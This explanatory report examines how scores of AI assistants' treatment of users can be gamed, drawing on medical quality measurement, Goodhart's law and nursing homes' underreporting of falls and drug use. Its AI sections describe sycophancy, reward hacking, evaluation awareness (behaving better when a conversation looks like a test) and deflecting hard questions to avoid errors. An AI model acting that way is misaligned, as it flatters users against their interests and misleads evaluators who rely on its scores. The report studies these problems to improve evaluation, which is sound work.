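# Measuring how well AI assistants treat their users when the measures can be gamed

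## What is being measured, and who pushes on the score

An AI assistant is a program that runs on a large language model and answers questions or gives advice in ordinary conversation. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) draws on a random sample of one million conversations with one such assistant, Claude, from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left 639,000 conversations, and in roughly 6% of these the user asked what to do about something in their own life. Of these roughly 38,000 conversations, 27% concerned health and wellness, 26% work, 12% relationships and 11% personal finance. Some users asked about medication doses, infant care or credit card debt, and some told Claude they had come to it because they could not reach or afford a professional.

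Developers, regulators and organisations that buy AI assistants want to know whether the assistants treat their users well, and eventually they want a score. But when a developer trains its assistant to score well, releases the version with the best score, or advertises the score, the score can rise while the quality it is meant to measure stays the same or falls. Hospitals, nursing homes and other care providers have faced this problem for decades, so their experience is a natural source of methods and warnings.

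### Conduct, and why it has no answer key

Suppose people consult an AI assistant about health, money and relationships, and one user, a woman of seventy, writes that her new blood-pressure tablets make her dizzy and asks whether she can stop taking them. The assistant's *conduct* is everything it says and does towards her, including what it leaves out. Part of that conduct has a right answer. A grader can use a reference book to check what the assistant says about whether her drug often causes dizziness and whether stopping it suddenly is dangerous. The rest is harder to grade, such as whether the assistant asked if she has fallen, whether it told her to ring her pharmacist today or only added a line about consulting a professional, and whether it responded if she mentioned in passing that she halves her tablets to save money.

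Such questions have no answer key, partly because people want several things from advice and rank them differently. Medicine has the same difficulty. The physician Avedis Donabedian, whose work shaped the study of health care quality, wrote in *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (1966, reprinted 2005) that the definition of quality may be "almost anything anyone wishes it to be", though it ordinarily reflects the values of the medical system and society. He cited a study in which 24 administrative officials came up with 80 criteria for evaluating patient care.

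Users may also prefer worse advice, because *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, can be pleasant to receive. Anthropic ran an automatic classifier over the guidance conversations and found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. It was more common when users pushed back (18%) than when they did not (9%). If an assistant hears only a man's side and tells him that his partner is plainly in the wrong, he may leave the conversation content but worse off. A grader who has only his account can tell that the confident verdict was unwarranted, but not what the correct verdict is.

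### Structure, process and outcome

Donabedian described three aspects of medical care that can be used to judge it. *Structure* is the setting, including facilities, equipment, staff qualifications and how an institution organises and finances itself. *Process* is what clinicians do, such as taking a history, choosing tests, justifying a diagnosis and following up. *Outcome* is the result for the patient, such as recovery, restored function or survival.

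Structure is fairly easy to check, but in his view its relationship to process and outcome is often not well established. For an assistant, structure would include the developer's safety staff, its written policies, and whether the product can transfer a user to a person. An auditor could verify all of that without reading any conversations, and would still not know what the woman with the dizziness was told. An evaluation therefore has to rely mainly on process, outcome, and what users report.

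An *outcome measure* records what happened to the user afterwards, such as whether the woman made a sound decision about her tablets, whether she fell, and how she was some weeks later. Donabedian regarded outcomes as the "ultimate validators" of medical care but listed many reasons for caution. Many things besides care affect outcomes, some outcomes take decades to appear, and a poor average does not show what went wrong. Even an outcome that seems indisputable can mislead, as when surgeons fixed a congenitally dislocated hip in a position that counted as good medicine for white patients but could cripple a Navajo patient who spent much of the day on the floor or in the saddle. An assistant's effect is especially hard to separate from other influences, because the woman also has a doctor, a search engine, and perhaps a daughter. In Anthropic's sample, 22% of people mentioned other sources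 of support, and the transcripts could not show whether Claude had changed anyone's mind or whom they would otherwise have asked.

*Inspection* checks the conduct itself against a written standard. It can be done by people or by a *judge model*, a language model that grades another model's responses. This is Donabedian's assessment of process, and it is fair to a doctor who did everything right but still lost the patient. It is also less conclusive than a count of recoveries, because the standard rests on agreement among experts, and the judgement becomes ambiguous where equally legitimate authorities differ. Donabedian held in *The quality of care* (1988) that assessors need detailed information about the causal links between structure, process and outcome before they begin. Clinical trials have established many such links in medicine, but far fewer are known for chatbot advice, so an item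 like "asks about falls" enters the standard mostly because clinicians think it belongs there.

*User-reported experience* is what users say about an interaction, in ratings, surveys, choices or complaints. Donabedian classed patient satisfaction as an outcome, but user-reported experience needs its own category because it can differ from the other outcomes. The US National Institutes of Health teaching text *Evaluating the Quality of Health Care* warns that patients may be satisfied with poor care. But users know things that nobody else does, such as whether they understood the advice and whether it answered the question they meant to ask.

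*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) collected all three kinds of evidence about one system. At a Boston clinic, 100 patients described their complaint to AMIE, a medical chatbot from Google, before an urgent-care appointment. The patients rated the conversation, physicians graded the transcripts, and eight weeks after the visit a panel read the medical charts to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 88 of the 98 cases that the researchers could analyse. Patients and physicians both rated most conversations favourably, but physicians gave higher marks on the questions that both groups answered. Patients were noticeably lukewarm about honesty and confidentiality, which inspection of the transcripts alone would not have revealed.

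In 52 of the 98 cases in the chart review, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on a clinician's judgement. The researchers had sent AMIE's list to the treating clinician before the visit. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in those 52 cases, perhaps because the list influenced the diagnosis, although simpler complaints would produce the same pattern. The review also cannot show whether patients fared better for having used AMIE, because the study had no comparison group.

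### Two laws about targets

All three signals are *proxies*, measurable quantities that stand in for the quality people care about. Two observations from around the 1970s describe what tends to happen to a proxy once people use it to guide decisions.

In 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, and his colleagues reported that the public's demand for money had a fairly stable relationship to incomes and interest rates. The Bank used this as one argument for dropping its direct controls on bank lending, since interest rates alone could control the money supply if the relationship held. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, which includes interest-bearing deposits. Goodhart attributed much of the breakdown to the policy change, which had encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering far better rates.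 In a half-joking footnote written for a 1975 conference in Australia, he stated what is now called *Goodhart's law*, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The observation behind the joke is less well known but more useful. Between 1972 and 1974, these relationships broke down in most developed countries, and the breakdown was almost always worst for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its indicator. In Britain, the relationship for narrow money, which the Bank of England had not chosen, continued to hold.

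The American psychologist Donald Campbell came to a similar conclusion from evaluating social programmes. *Campbell's law* is that the more a number counts in public decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. Campbell found examples of both in policing. Departments under pressure over their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solve, could corrupt the statistic by failing to record complaints. They could also distort justice by helping a burglar get a lighter sentence in return for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. Campbell's clearest case came from a school programme in Texarkana, where private contractors were paid according to pupils' gains on a test and taught the answers to items on it. When an outside evaluator found out, the contractors replied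 that higher scores on the test were the agreed goal.

*Gaming* means raising a score without raising the quality the score is meant to measure. It can happen without anyone intending it.

### Who pushes on an assistant's score

*Optimization pressure* is how strongly training, model selection or commercial reward pushes a score upwards. Training applies it most directly. A language model first learns to predict text, which enables it to continue a conversation in many manners, good and bad. The developer then trains it towards the manner it wants. In preference training, the model writes two replies to the same message and a person picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, which scores a reply to a conversation higher the more likely people would be to pick it. The assistant then writes new replies, the reward model scores them,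 and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely. This cycle repeats many times without a person checking each reply. If the people who made the original choices slightly favoured answers for being agreeable, the reward model learns to score such answers higher, and training pushes the assistant towards them.

Developers can also train on a *rubric*, a written list of weighted criteria. For the woman with the dizziness, it might award five points for a warning about stopping the drug suddenly and three for a question about falls, and deduct four for an invented fact about the drug. A judge model checks each reply against the list, and the total becomes the reward. Outsiders can read a rubric and object to it, but somebody has to choose the weights, which has been a problem in medicine too. Donabedian compared two schemes for scoring physicians, one that gave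 clinical records 2 points out of 107 and another that gave them 30 out of 100, and called the weighting arbitrary.

In its work on relationship advice, for example, Anthropic identified ways users push back and built artificial scenarios from them to create training data. Claude wrote two responses to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well they followed the company's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The next model, Opus 4.7, showed half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. Much else had changed between the two models, and Anthropic does not claim to know how much of the drop came from the new training data. Claude models also did the grading for both the training and the study, so they could have shared a blind spot, and staff checked only a small subset of the grades by hand.

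Choosing among candidate models can also inflate the score, even if none of them trained on the test. Suppose a developer makes ten versions of the assistant, runs them all through the same evaluation and releases the winner. Some of the winner's lead will come from quality, some from luck, and some from a better fit to that particular evaluation. Testing more candidates and reusing the same test more often give luck and fit more chances to determine which version wins, an effect statisticians can calculate.

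Companies also have a financial interest in the score. Health questions were already among the most popular uses of ChatGPT when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, as Goldman reported in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026). The product lets users connect data from apps, wearable devices and medical records. A company competing for such users has good reason to want high scores it can publicize, and it often decides which tests to run and which results to publish. The pursuit of revenue can also have a less visible effect, because managers who keep the product changes that bring people back may be rewarding flattery.

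The model itself can distort the score through *evaluation awareness*, its ability to recognise a test. Invented test cases tend to be neater than real messages, with one problem each and all the relevant facts supplied. If the assistant takes more care with conversations like that, its score measures how it behaves in tests, not the quality of the advice that the woman of seventy gets. Donabedian worried about a similar problem with physicians, who may practise differently when a colleague is watching. Researchers had assured him that physicians often did not know the study's true purpose, soon got used to the observer and could not change confirmed habits anyway, but he still regarded the size of the effect as an unsolved problem. These assurances are weaker for a model, because it does not get used to an observer over an afternoon, and training can give it one habit for conversations that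 look like tests and another for the rest.

### How far the comparison with care providers goes

As in medicine, the person being helped often cannot judge the technical quality of the help, the provider produces much of the evidence about itself, and its income may depend on its rating. Donabedian's distinction between the capacity to give good care and the care people actually receive also applies to AI assistants. Hypothetical cases can show what an assistant is able to do, but only a representative sample of real conversations shows how it actually treats its users.

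The comparison with medical care first breaks down over records. Donabedian discussed at length whether a reviewer working from a medical chart is rating the care or the chart, because good doctors may keep poor notes. In one Michigan study of hospital admissions and lengths of stay, interviews with the attending physicians changed the verdict in 12.6% of cases. A chat transcript contains every word exchanged between the user and the assistant, so anything missing from it was also missing from the assistant's conduct. But someone still decides which transcripts an inspector sees, and privacy restricts who may read them, which is why Anthropic relied on automated graders. The transcript also doesn't show what happens after the conversation ends.

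Evaluators can also test a model on the same case hundreds of times, with no memory of earlier attempts, and change only one detail, such as the patient's age or how firmly she objects. They routinely do this with models but can't do it with doctors. Anthropic took real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic, all shared by users through the feedback button. It gave new models part of each conversation as though it were their own and graded what they wrote next. This is a severe test because Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation. The advantage of repeated testing lasts only as long as users get the same model that was tested. At the Boston clinic, Brodeur and colleagues switched AMIE to a different underlying model after 50 encounters because its replies had become too slow. They expected only a minimal loss of performance, but their headline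 results combine both models under one name.

The largest difference is intent. When a nursing home leaves falls out of its reports, somebody has omitted them or at least ignored the omission. Training can produce a misleading score without anyone doing either. The algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour raised the score, so if warm agreement raised it, the assistant grows more agreeable even if every engineer involved wanted candour. An auditor who looks for a motive, an altered file or a whistleblower may therefore find nothing. A *held-out measure*, one that the developer never uses to train or select the assistant, can expose the problem. Narrow money served as such a measure for the Bank of England by accident. The Bank had not made it the preferred gauge, and it still worked in 1973.

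## How care providers have gamed reported quality measures

American nursing homes also have a held-out measure of this kind, although nobody designed it as one. A nursing home's own staff write the records from which the government calculates its published fall rate. But when a resident breaks a hip and goes to hospital, the hospital bills Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. The nursing home plays no part in preparing that bill, so researchers with access to both the records and the bills can check one against the other.

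Nursing home staff complete a standard assessment, the Minimum Data Set, for each resident on arrival, every 90 days after that, and on departure, including transfers to hospital. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, uses the answers to calculate quality measures, such as the percentage of residents who had a fall with a major injury. CMS publishes these measures on its Care Compare website, along with a rating of one to five stars for each home that also reflects staffing and health inspections. A home can improve its figures by providing better care, but also by leaving out bad events, moving them into a category that doesn't count, admitting residents who are less likely to have them, or overstating staffing and results.

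### Falls and pressure ulcers that homes left out

The Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), which investigates federal health programmes, checked whether nursing homes had reported residents' serious falls in *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025). Investigators searched Medicare hospital claims from July 2022 to June 2023 for admissions after a fall that had caused a fracture, a dislocated joint or a serious head injury. They kept the patients whom a nursing home had discharged within a day of the admission. Then they read the home's discharge assessment, which has to state how many such falls the resident had suffered, and counted the fall as unreported if it listed none.

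Nursing homes failed to report 18,369 of 42,236 falls (43%), according to HHS OIG's *Serious Falls in Nursing Homes* (2026). Its slides also give a total of 42,864, which includes 628 falls that investigators left out of the reporting analysis because they could not match them to a discharge assessment.

The nursing homes that looked safest had reported the smallest share of their falls. Homes with a published fall rate of 2% or lower had left out almost two-thirds of the falls that investigators found, while those with a rate of 5% or higher had left out about one-third. One large nonprofit home in New York, with five stars and a published rate of 1.3% against a national average of 3.4%, had reported 3 of its 13 falls. Families could not have used star ratings to spot the underreporting, since five-star homes as a group omitted 45% of their falls and one-star homes 43%.

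This pattern is partly arithmetic. CMS calculates the published rate from what homes report, so a home that omits falls for any reason tends to have a low rate. That can mislead families who use the website, but it is not evidence of intent, and HHS OIG did not try to find out why homes failed to report. Staff may not know how badly a resident is hurt when the ambulance leaves, although CMS expects them to correct the assessment once they find out. Homes omitted 27% of falls among long-stay residents, the only falls that count towards the star rating, and 54% of falls among short-stay residents, which fits poorly with a deliberate effort to protect the rating. The omission rate also varied with ownership (45% in for-profit homes and 33% in government-owned homes) and location (from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC).

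The inspector general had already found the same underreporting among agencies that send nurses and therapists to people's homes. HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* showed that agencies left 55% of serious falls out of their assessments, and again those with the lowest published fall rates reported falls less often than the rest. For many patients hospitalized after a fall, the investigators could find no assessment linked to the hospital stay.

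Nursing homes have also underreported pressure ulcers, the wounds that form when an immobile person lies too long in one position. In *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, Sanghavi and Chen (2023) linked hospital claims to assessments for long-stay residents of 13,179 homes between 2011 and 2017. They counted only residents who returned to the same home after hospital, so that staff could have learned what had happened. The homes had reported 60.0% of the serious falls and 67.7% of the severe ulcers.

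In states where nursing homes reported more of their falls, they tended to report fewer of their ulcers. The data therefore do not support sorting homes into honest and dishonest ones, and an auditor who has confirmed a home's fall reports has learned little about its ulcer reports. Sanghavi and Chen explain this pattern by saying that homes report more completely the events they see more often. Falls were about twice as common among white residents as among Black residents, the reverse was true of severe ulcers, and American nursing homes are racially segregated. Much of the underreporting may therefore come from what staff are used to looking for.

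### Why uneven reporting does more damage than low reporting

Suppose homes A and B each have 100 residents. In one year, 10 residents of home A have a serious fall, and the home reports 9. In home B, 12 residents have a serious fall, and the home reports 5. The website shows a serious fall rate of 9% for A and 5% for B, so a family looking for the safer home chooses B, where more residents have serious falls.

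If both homes had left out 43% of their falls, the published rates would have been 5.7% and 6.8%. Both are far too low, but a family could still choose correctly because the order is right. The order reverses when B's reporting rate divided by A's is less than A's true falls divided by B's, which here is 10/12, or 83%. Since A reports 90% of its falls, B looks better if it reports less than 75% of its own, meaning 8 or fewer of its 12. The closer two homes are in true quality, the smaller the difference in reporting needed to reverse their order.

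Nursing homes vary widely in how many of their serious falls they report. About three in ten of the homes that Sanghavi and Chen studied reported fewer than half, averaging 33.0%, and about as many reported more than 80%, averaging 94.3%. The low and high reporters sent residents to hospital after falls at nearly the same rate (1.2 and 1.3 per 100 residents), but their published fall rates were 2.63% and 3.71%. The homes that reported most of their falls therefore looked about 40% worse. The low reporters also had a better star rating for quality measures (3.69 against 3.52), although inspectors, who made their own assessments, rated them lower (2.69 against 2.84).

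The same reversal is likely in comparisons of AI assistants that rely on developers' own counts of harm. A developer that searches hard for bad advice about medication will find more of it than one that waits for complaints, so the more careful developer can look worse.

### Antipsychotic drugs and the diagnoses that excuse them

A home can also record an event in a category that the measure ignores. Antipsychotic drugs treat schizophrenia, but nursing homes have long given them to residents with dementia to control agitation or wandering, which CMS regards as very dangerous. In 2012 CMS began publishing the percentage of each home's residents who received these drugs, and in 2015 it added the figure to the star rating. The calculation leaves out residents with schizophrenia, Tourette's syndrome or Huntington's disease, because the drugs may be appropriate for them. A home could therefore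 lower its figure without changing any prescriptions, either by not recording the drug or by recording one of the three diagnoses.

Chen and Grabowski (2023), in *Nursing homes underreport antipsychotic use but overreport diagnoses qualifying for appropriate use*, compared nursing homes' assessments of 238,778 long-stay residents with pharmacy claims and hospital and doctor bills, quarter by quarter, for 2018 and 2019. When pharmacy claims showed that a resident was on an antipsychotic, the home's assessment recorded it 87.8% of the time. When the assessment listed schizophrenia, a hospital or doctor had billed for that diagnosis in the preceding year only 54.8% of the time.

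Careless record-keeping ought to produce mismatches in both directions, but these went mostly one way. Among cases where both sources agreed that the resident took an antipsychotic, 16.2% had a diagnosis that excused the drug's use only in the home's assessment, and 1.7% had one only in the claims. The residents' age is another reason for suspicion, since they were 83 on average and most people with schizophrenia are diagnosed by age 40.

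Chen and Grabowski do not call the diagnoses false. Homes may have examined residents with dementia more closely after CMS began its campaign against these drugs, or improved their paperwork to justify prescriptions. The claims data for residents in private Medicare plans also have gaps. But in pilot audits, CMS found residents with a recorded diagnosis of schizophrenia and no comprehensive psychiatric evaluation. Since January 2023, it has audited selected homes and cut a home's quality-measure rating to one star if the coding is inaccurate.

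Homes failed to record the drugs themselves much less often than they failed to record falls. Chen and Grabowski suggest that this may be because of regulators' attention, or because some homes' software copies prescriptions into the assessment automatically. If the software is the reason, one way to reduce omissions is to remove the provider's choice about what to record.

CMS's *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025) describes how CMS has since rebuilt the measure. The new version counts antipsychotics that appear in insurance claims even if the home did not record them, and it checks the diagnoses that exempt residents from the measure against claims. CMS calculated that the national figure would rise from 14.64% to 16.98%. Residents were not taking more drugs, so the difference of 2.34 percentage points is an estimate of how much the old measure missed.

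The new measure has drawbacks too. It went public in January 2026, three months later than planned, with data from July to September 2025. *Understanding the Long Stay Antipsychotic Quality Measure*, an article in the trade magazine *Provider*, warned homes that the public would now see their improvements later. The January figures also contained a mistake in the opposite direction from the old one. *CMS Releases Updated Five-Star Quality Rating Program Technical User’s Guide*, a notice from the industry's trade association, AHCA/NCAL, reports that CMS had wrongly counted some residents with a history of schizophrenia and corrected this in April. The effect on scores was small, but it fell on homes that had a valid reason for those residents to be excluded.

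### Choosing residents who will not spoil the figures

Homes could exploit the antipsychotic measure's exclusion of residents with schizophrenia by over-diagnosing the illness. But without the exclusion, a home could improve its figure by turning away people who have schizophrenia.

Most of the measures offer less protection than that. *Public Quality Reporting and Nursing Home Admission Decisions*, a 2022 letter to the medical journal JAMDA, explains that the designers of the long-stay measures deliberately adjusted them very little for how ill a home's residents are, and allowed few exclusions. As a result, the scores tend to underestimate the quality of care given to less healthy patients. For example, two homes might give equally good care, with 2% of robust residents and 6% of frail ones having a serious fall each year. If one home has 80 robust residents and 20 frail ones, 2.8% of its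 residents will have a serious fall each year. If the other has 20 robust residents and 80 frail ones, 5.2% will. A manager can therefore lower the fall rate by admitting fewer frail people instead of hiring more staff.

Nursing homes have some of the information they would need to turn away frail applicants. Before the falls, they had identified risk factors in 98% of the residents in the HHS OIG count of serious falls, although those factors may be just as common among residents who never fall. This doesn't prove that homes turn frail people away. An investigator would need to know who was refused admission, and the Minimum Data Set covers people only once they become residents. The evidence for selection is therefore much weaker than the evidence for omission.

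Assistants can also select, by answering easy questions and sending people with hard ones to a professional. If an assistant only tells the woman with dizziness to consult her doctor, it avoids risking a wrong answer about her tablets. An evaluator is better placed to detect such selection than a nursing home inspector, because the transcript contains the refusal.

### Inflated self-reports in California

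Between 2009 and 2013, nursing homes reported their own staffing levels as well as residents' falls and drugs, and strong self-reports could raise a home's rating as much as two stars above the one inspectors gave it. *Five-star ratings for sub-par service* (Han, Yaraghi and Gopal, 2016) examined 1,219 homes in California over those five years. Homes with three stars overall made an average profit of $10.44 per resident per day, and homes with five stars made $16.88. Homes with more to gain were more likely to improve their rating through self-reports.

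Over the period, the share of homes with four or five stars rose from about 40% to 60% for quality measures and from 35% to 55% overall. The distribution of inspection stars did not change. This might suggest that homes improved only on the measures they reported themselves, and the University of Minnesota School of Public Health drew a similar contrast when it presented a later study of the ratings.

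But inspection stars cannot show a general improvement, because CMS awards them by quota. Under CMS's *Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2026), the best 10% of homes in each state receive five stars for inspections, the worst 20% receive one, and the rest are split equally among two, three and four. CMS resets the thresholds every month to keep these proportions steady. If every home in California had halved its violations, the distribution would have looked the same, so the lack of change doesn't show whether care improved.

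Han and colleagues also had evidence unaffected by the quota. In any one year, a home's inspection stars and self-reported stars correlated at only about 0.2, and its self-reports correlated slightly negatively (−0.094) with the following year's inspection. If homes had really improved, inspectors would probably have noticed. Still, inspections and quality measures cover partly different things, which would weaken the correlation even if every report were true.

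Their best test used complaints about homes to the state's public health department. Among homes with five stars overall, those that inspectors had also given five averaged 2.4 complaints, and those that inspectors had given three averaged 4.1. Homes with the same inspection rating mostly drew similar numbers of complaints, whether or not self-reports had raised their overall rating. But among homes with four stars from inspectors, those that self-reports had raised to five drew significantly fewer complaints than those that had not reached five, as one would expect if some of them really were better.

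Han and colleagues then estimated how many homes were inflating their self-reports. They considered 1,345 yearly records honest because self-reports had not raised the home's overall rating and complaints were below the median for homes with similar self-reports. They used these records to build a statistical model that predicts a home's rating from its size, ownership and other characteristics. They applied the model to the remaining 3,033 records and flagged a home as a likely inflator if its rating was above the model's upper limit for that home.

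In the 2016 version, using 95% confidence intervals, the model flagged 184 records, which is 6.07% of the suspect records and about 4% of all 4,378 records. *Nursing Homes Gaming System to Improve Medicare Star Ratings* (Hellegaard, 2018), the university's publicity for the published version, reported this as at least 6% of nursing homes. With 90% intervals, the number of flagged records doubles to 379, so the estimate depends heavily on the chosen confidence level. The honest group also excludes, by definition, any home that gained stars through self-reports, so a home that had really hired more nurses could end up among the suspects. Han and colleagues never observed a false report directly. Their work is good evidence that inflation existed, but much weaker evidence for any particular percentage.

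Staffing figures could be checked more directly once CMS began to collect payroll records. *Nursing Home Staffing Levels Often Fall Below CMS Expectations* (Kacik, 2019) reports on a *Health Affairs* study which found that homes' own figures for staff time per resident were higher than the payroll figures 70% of the time.

### How much of the improvement was real

Defenders of public reporting reply that some homes improved their scores by improving their care, and some evidence supports this. Huang and Hirth found that after the five-star system began, staffing rose by 9.2% on days without inspections. They also found that homes added staff for inspections, and that nonprofit and independent homes did this more than for-profit homes and chains. The inspector general found the reverse for unreported falls, so auditors should be wary of using ownership to decide which homes to suspect.

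Spending data can help test whether reported increases in staffing were real, because a home that adds staff hours has to pay for them. After the five-star system began, reported staffing tracked spending less closely for licensed practical nurses, who have less training than registered nurses. For registered nurses, the relationship weakened among for-profit homes with many residents on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Some of the reported increase therefore probably never happened, and the weakening was widespread enough that a few rogue homes are unlikely to explain it. But reported staffing was still related to spending, so homes may have raised staffing and then exaggerated the increase.

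Some of the rise in ratings may have come from a change in the data used to calculate them, rather than from better care or gaming. CMS reviewed the first five years and found that the overall rating had risen at 48.7% of homes and fallen at 23.4%. Ratings for quality measures had risen most steeply after July 2012, when CMS began to calculate them from a new version of the Minimum Data Set.

Reporting may also have improved. Sanghavi and Chen found that homes reported 60% of serious falls among long-stay residents in 2011 to 2017, and the inspector general's figures imply 73% for 2022 to 2023. The two studies matched records differently, so the comparison is rough. Better reporting would have raised homes' published fall rates even if residents fell no more often than before.

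CMS raised the thresholds for its quality-measure rating by half of the average improvement in scores since January 2025, according to AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Updates Five-Star Technical User’s Guide for July 2026 Refresh*. This keeps five stars from becoming too common, but it can't distinguish better care from less accurate reporting. A nursing home that reports every fall must meet the same higher threshold as homes that leave falls out.

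### How investigators found the false figures

Investigators caught nearly all of this by comparing the provider's record with one that somebody else had made for another purpose. The falls and ulcers showed up in claims that hospitals submitted to get paid, and the antipsychotics showed up in pharmacy bills. Payroll records revealed the overstated staffing, and complaints to the state cast doubt on the star ratings.

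What a check finds depends as much on which record it starts from as on who wrote the record. Earlier government reviews had also checked assessments for accuracy, but Sanghavi and Chen point out that these reviews relied heavily on the assessments as a starting point, and so missed events that homes had not reported. An investigator looking for omissions has to start with the outside record and look for each event in the provider's files. Chen and Grabowski, who were looking for invented diagnoses, had to work in the other direction, from the home's assessment to the claims. CMS's new audits compare assessments with homes' own medical records. They should catch a fall that a nurse wrote in the chart but left out of the assessment, but they will miss a fall that nobody wrote down.

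An assistant's developer can also miss harm that happens after a conversation ends. If a 70-year-old woman stops taking her tablets on the assistant's advice and has a stroke a month later, only the hospital will have a record of the stroke.

Outside records have gaps as well. Hospital claims contain only the falls that led to an admission, so the inspector general could not calculate what each home's published rate should have been. When CMS asked a panel of experts how to bring claims into the falls measure, the panel split evenly between two proposals. One would add only falls that a home had reported as causing minor or no injury but that claims showed to be serious. The other would also add falls that appeared only in claims, and it alone would have caught a home that did not report a fall. CMS released new specifications in November 2025 that use both claims and assessments. The HHS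 OIG tracker still lists the OIG's two recommendations to CMS as unimplemented, with an update due in January 2027.

Once hospital claims are part of the published measure, they will no longer be a separate check on it. A nursing home cannot edit a hospital's bill, but it has some say in whether an injured resident goes to hospital.

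## How a score breaks when an assistant is trained or chosen on it

Choosing or training an assistant on a score can make the score misleading even if, unlike in the nursing homes, nobody leaves anything out of the record. Two simple models explain how. In the first, a developer who picks the highest-scoring candidate selects for measurement error as well as quality. In the second, effort moves towards the duties the score covers and away from the rest.

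### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose a developer scores 100 versions of an assistant. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats such a score as a sum, M = G + E, where G is the version's true quality and E is the measurement error. Assume G and E are independent and each follows a normal (bell-curve) distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5 times the standard deviation of quality.

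Quality and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of the winner's score of 3.5, and the winner's expected quality is only 1.8. If the developer tested the winner again with an independent error, the expected score would fall to 1.8. Choosing the winner was still worthwhile, because a version picked at random has an expected quality of 0. But a developer that advertises the 3.5 overstates its assistant's quality by a factor of two without falsifying anything.

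The score is also poor at distinguishing quality among the top-scoring versions. Its correlation with quality is 0.71 across all versions, but only about 0.30 among the top-scoring 1% of a large set, because those versions have similar scores but still differ a good deal in quality.

### When more selection makes things worse

With normally distributed errors, stricter selection keeps helping, with diminishing returns. Errors with a *heavy tail*, which are mostly small but occasionally enormous, are more dangerous. The chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as its size grows. A judge model might err roughly like this if it usually grades sensibly but gives a huge score to replies with some odd feature.

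Suppose one version in 1,000 has a quirk that adds 20 standard deviations to its score without changing its quality. A group of ten versions will probably include none with the quirk, but a group of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one. When it does, a version with the quirk almost always gets the highest score.

| Versions tested | Winner's expected score, normal errors only | Winner's expected quality, normal errors only | Winner's expected quality, with the quirk |
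|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

When some versions have the quirk, a developer that tests 1,000 versions ends up with a worse assistant but a far better score than one that tests 100.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a score's error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, raising the score threshold eventually brings the expected quality of the selected candidates back to the average of all candidates. This happens because almost every extremely high score comes from a huge error. If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps rising with the threshold.

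El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results suggest a rule of thumb for how selectively candidates can be picked by score when the score's errors are heavy-tailed. A correlation of 0.9 between score and quality justifies picking roughly the top half of the candidates, but nothing stricter. A correlation of 0.99 justifies picking the top 14%, and picking the top 1% safely requires 0.99995. A developer that shows its judge model agrees with doctors on ordinary replies has therefore shown little about how well the model judges the unusual replies that training will produce.

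So far the error has been unrelated to quality, but in personal advice the two will often be related. If a man gives an unfair account of a quarrel with his partner, agreeing with him is worse advice than it would be after a fair account, but he may like it just as much or more. The largest errors then occur in the worst replies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that in such cases selecting for a high score can make expected quality fall without limit, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) contains an example in which maximizing the score drives quality to its minimum.

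El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever the system has already shown. They scored 100,000 settings of the system with a measure that underestimated this effect but still correlated at 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. The setting with the highest score had a true value of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best setting. They do not treat so simple a simulation as compelling evidence about real systems, but many evaluators would be pleased with a correlation of 0.8.

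Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors by examining the scores that two small open-source models gave to random text and to a chatbot's replies. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one set was ambiguous. A search for text with abnormally high scores produced only small gains. These results suggest that the errors were light-tailed too. But Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent of quality, in which case light tails don't guarantee that optimizing the score will improve quality.

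### How effort moves to the duties that count

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed workers who have several duties, only some of which an employer can measure. If pay depends on the measured duties, workers shift effort towards them and away from the others. A teacher whose bonus depends on test results, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity or good manners.

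*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this *multitask model* to AI. *Reward hacking* is AI researchers' usual term for gaming by a model in training. In the paper's version, an assistant divides a fixed amount of effort among its duties. Each duty has a weight w, which is how much the developer cares about it, and a measured duty also has a weight r in the score. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the assistant's behaviour follows the score instead of the developer's real aims. The assistant then acts as if a measured duty had the weight λr + (1 − λ)w, and an unmeasured duty only (1 − λ)w.

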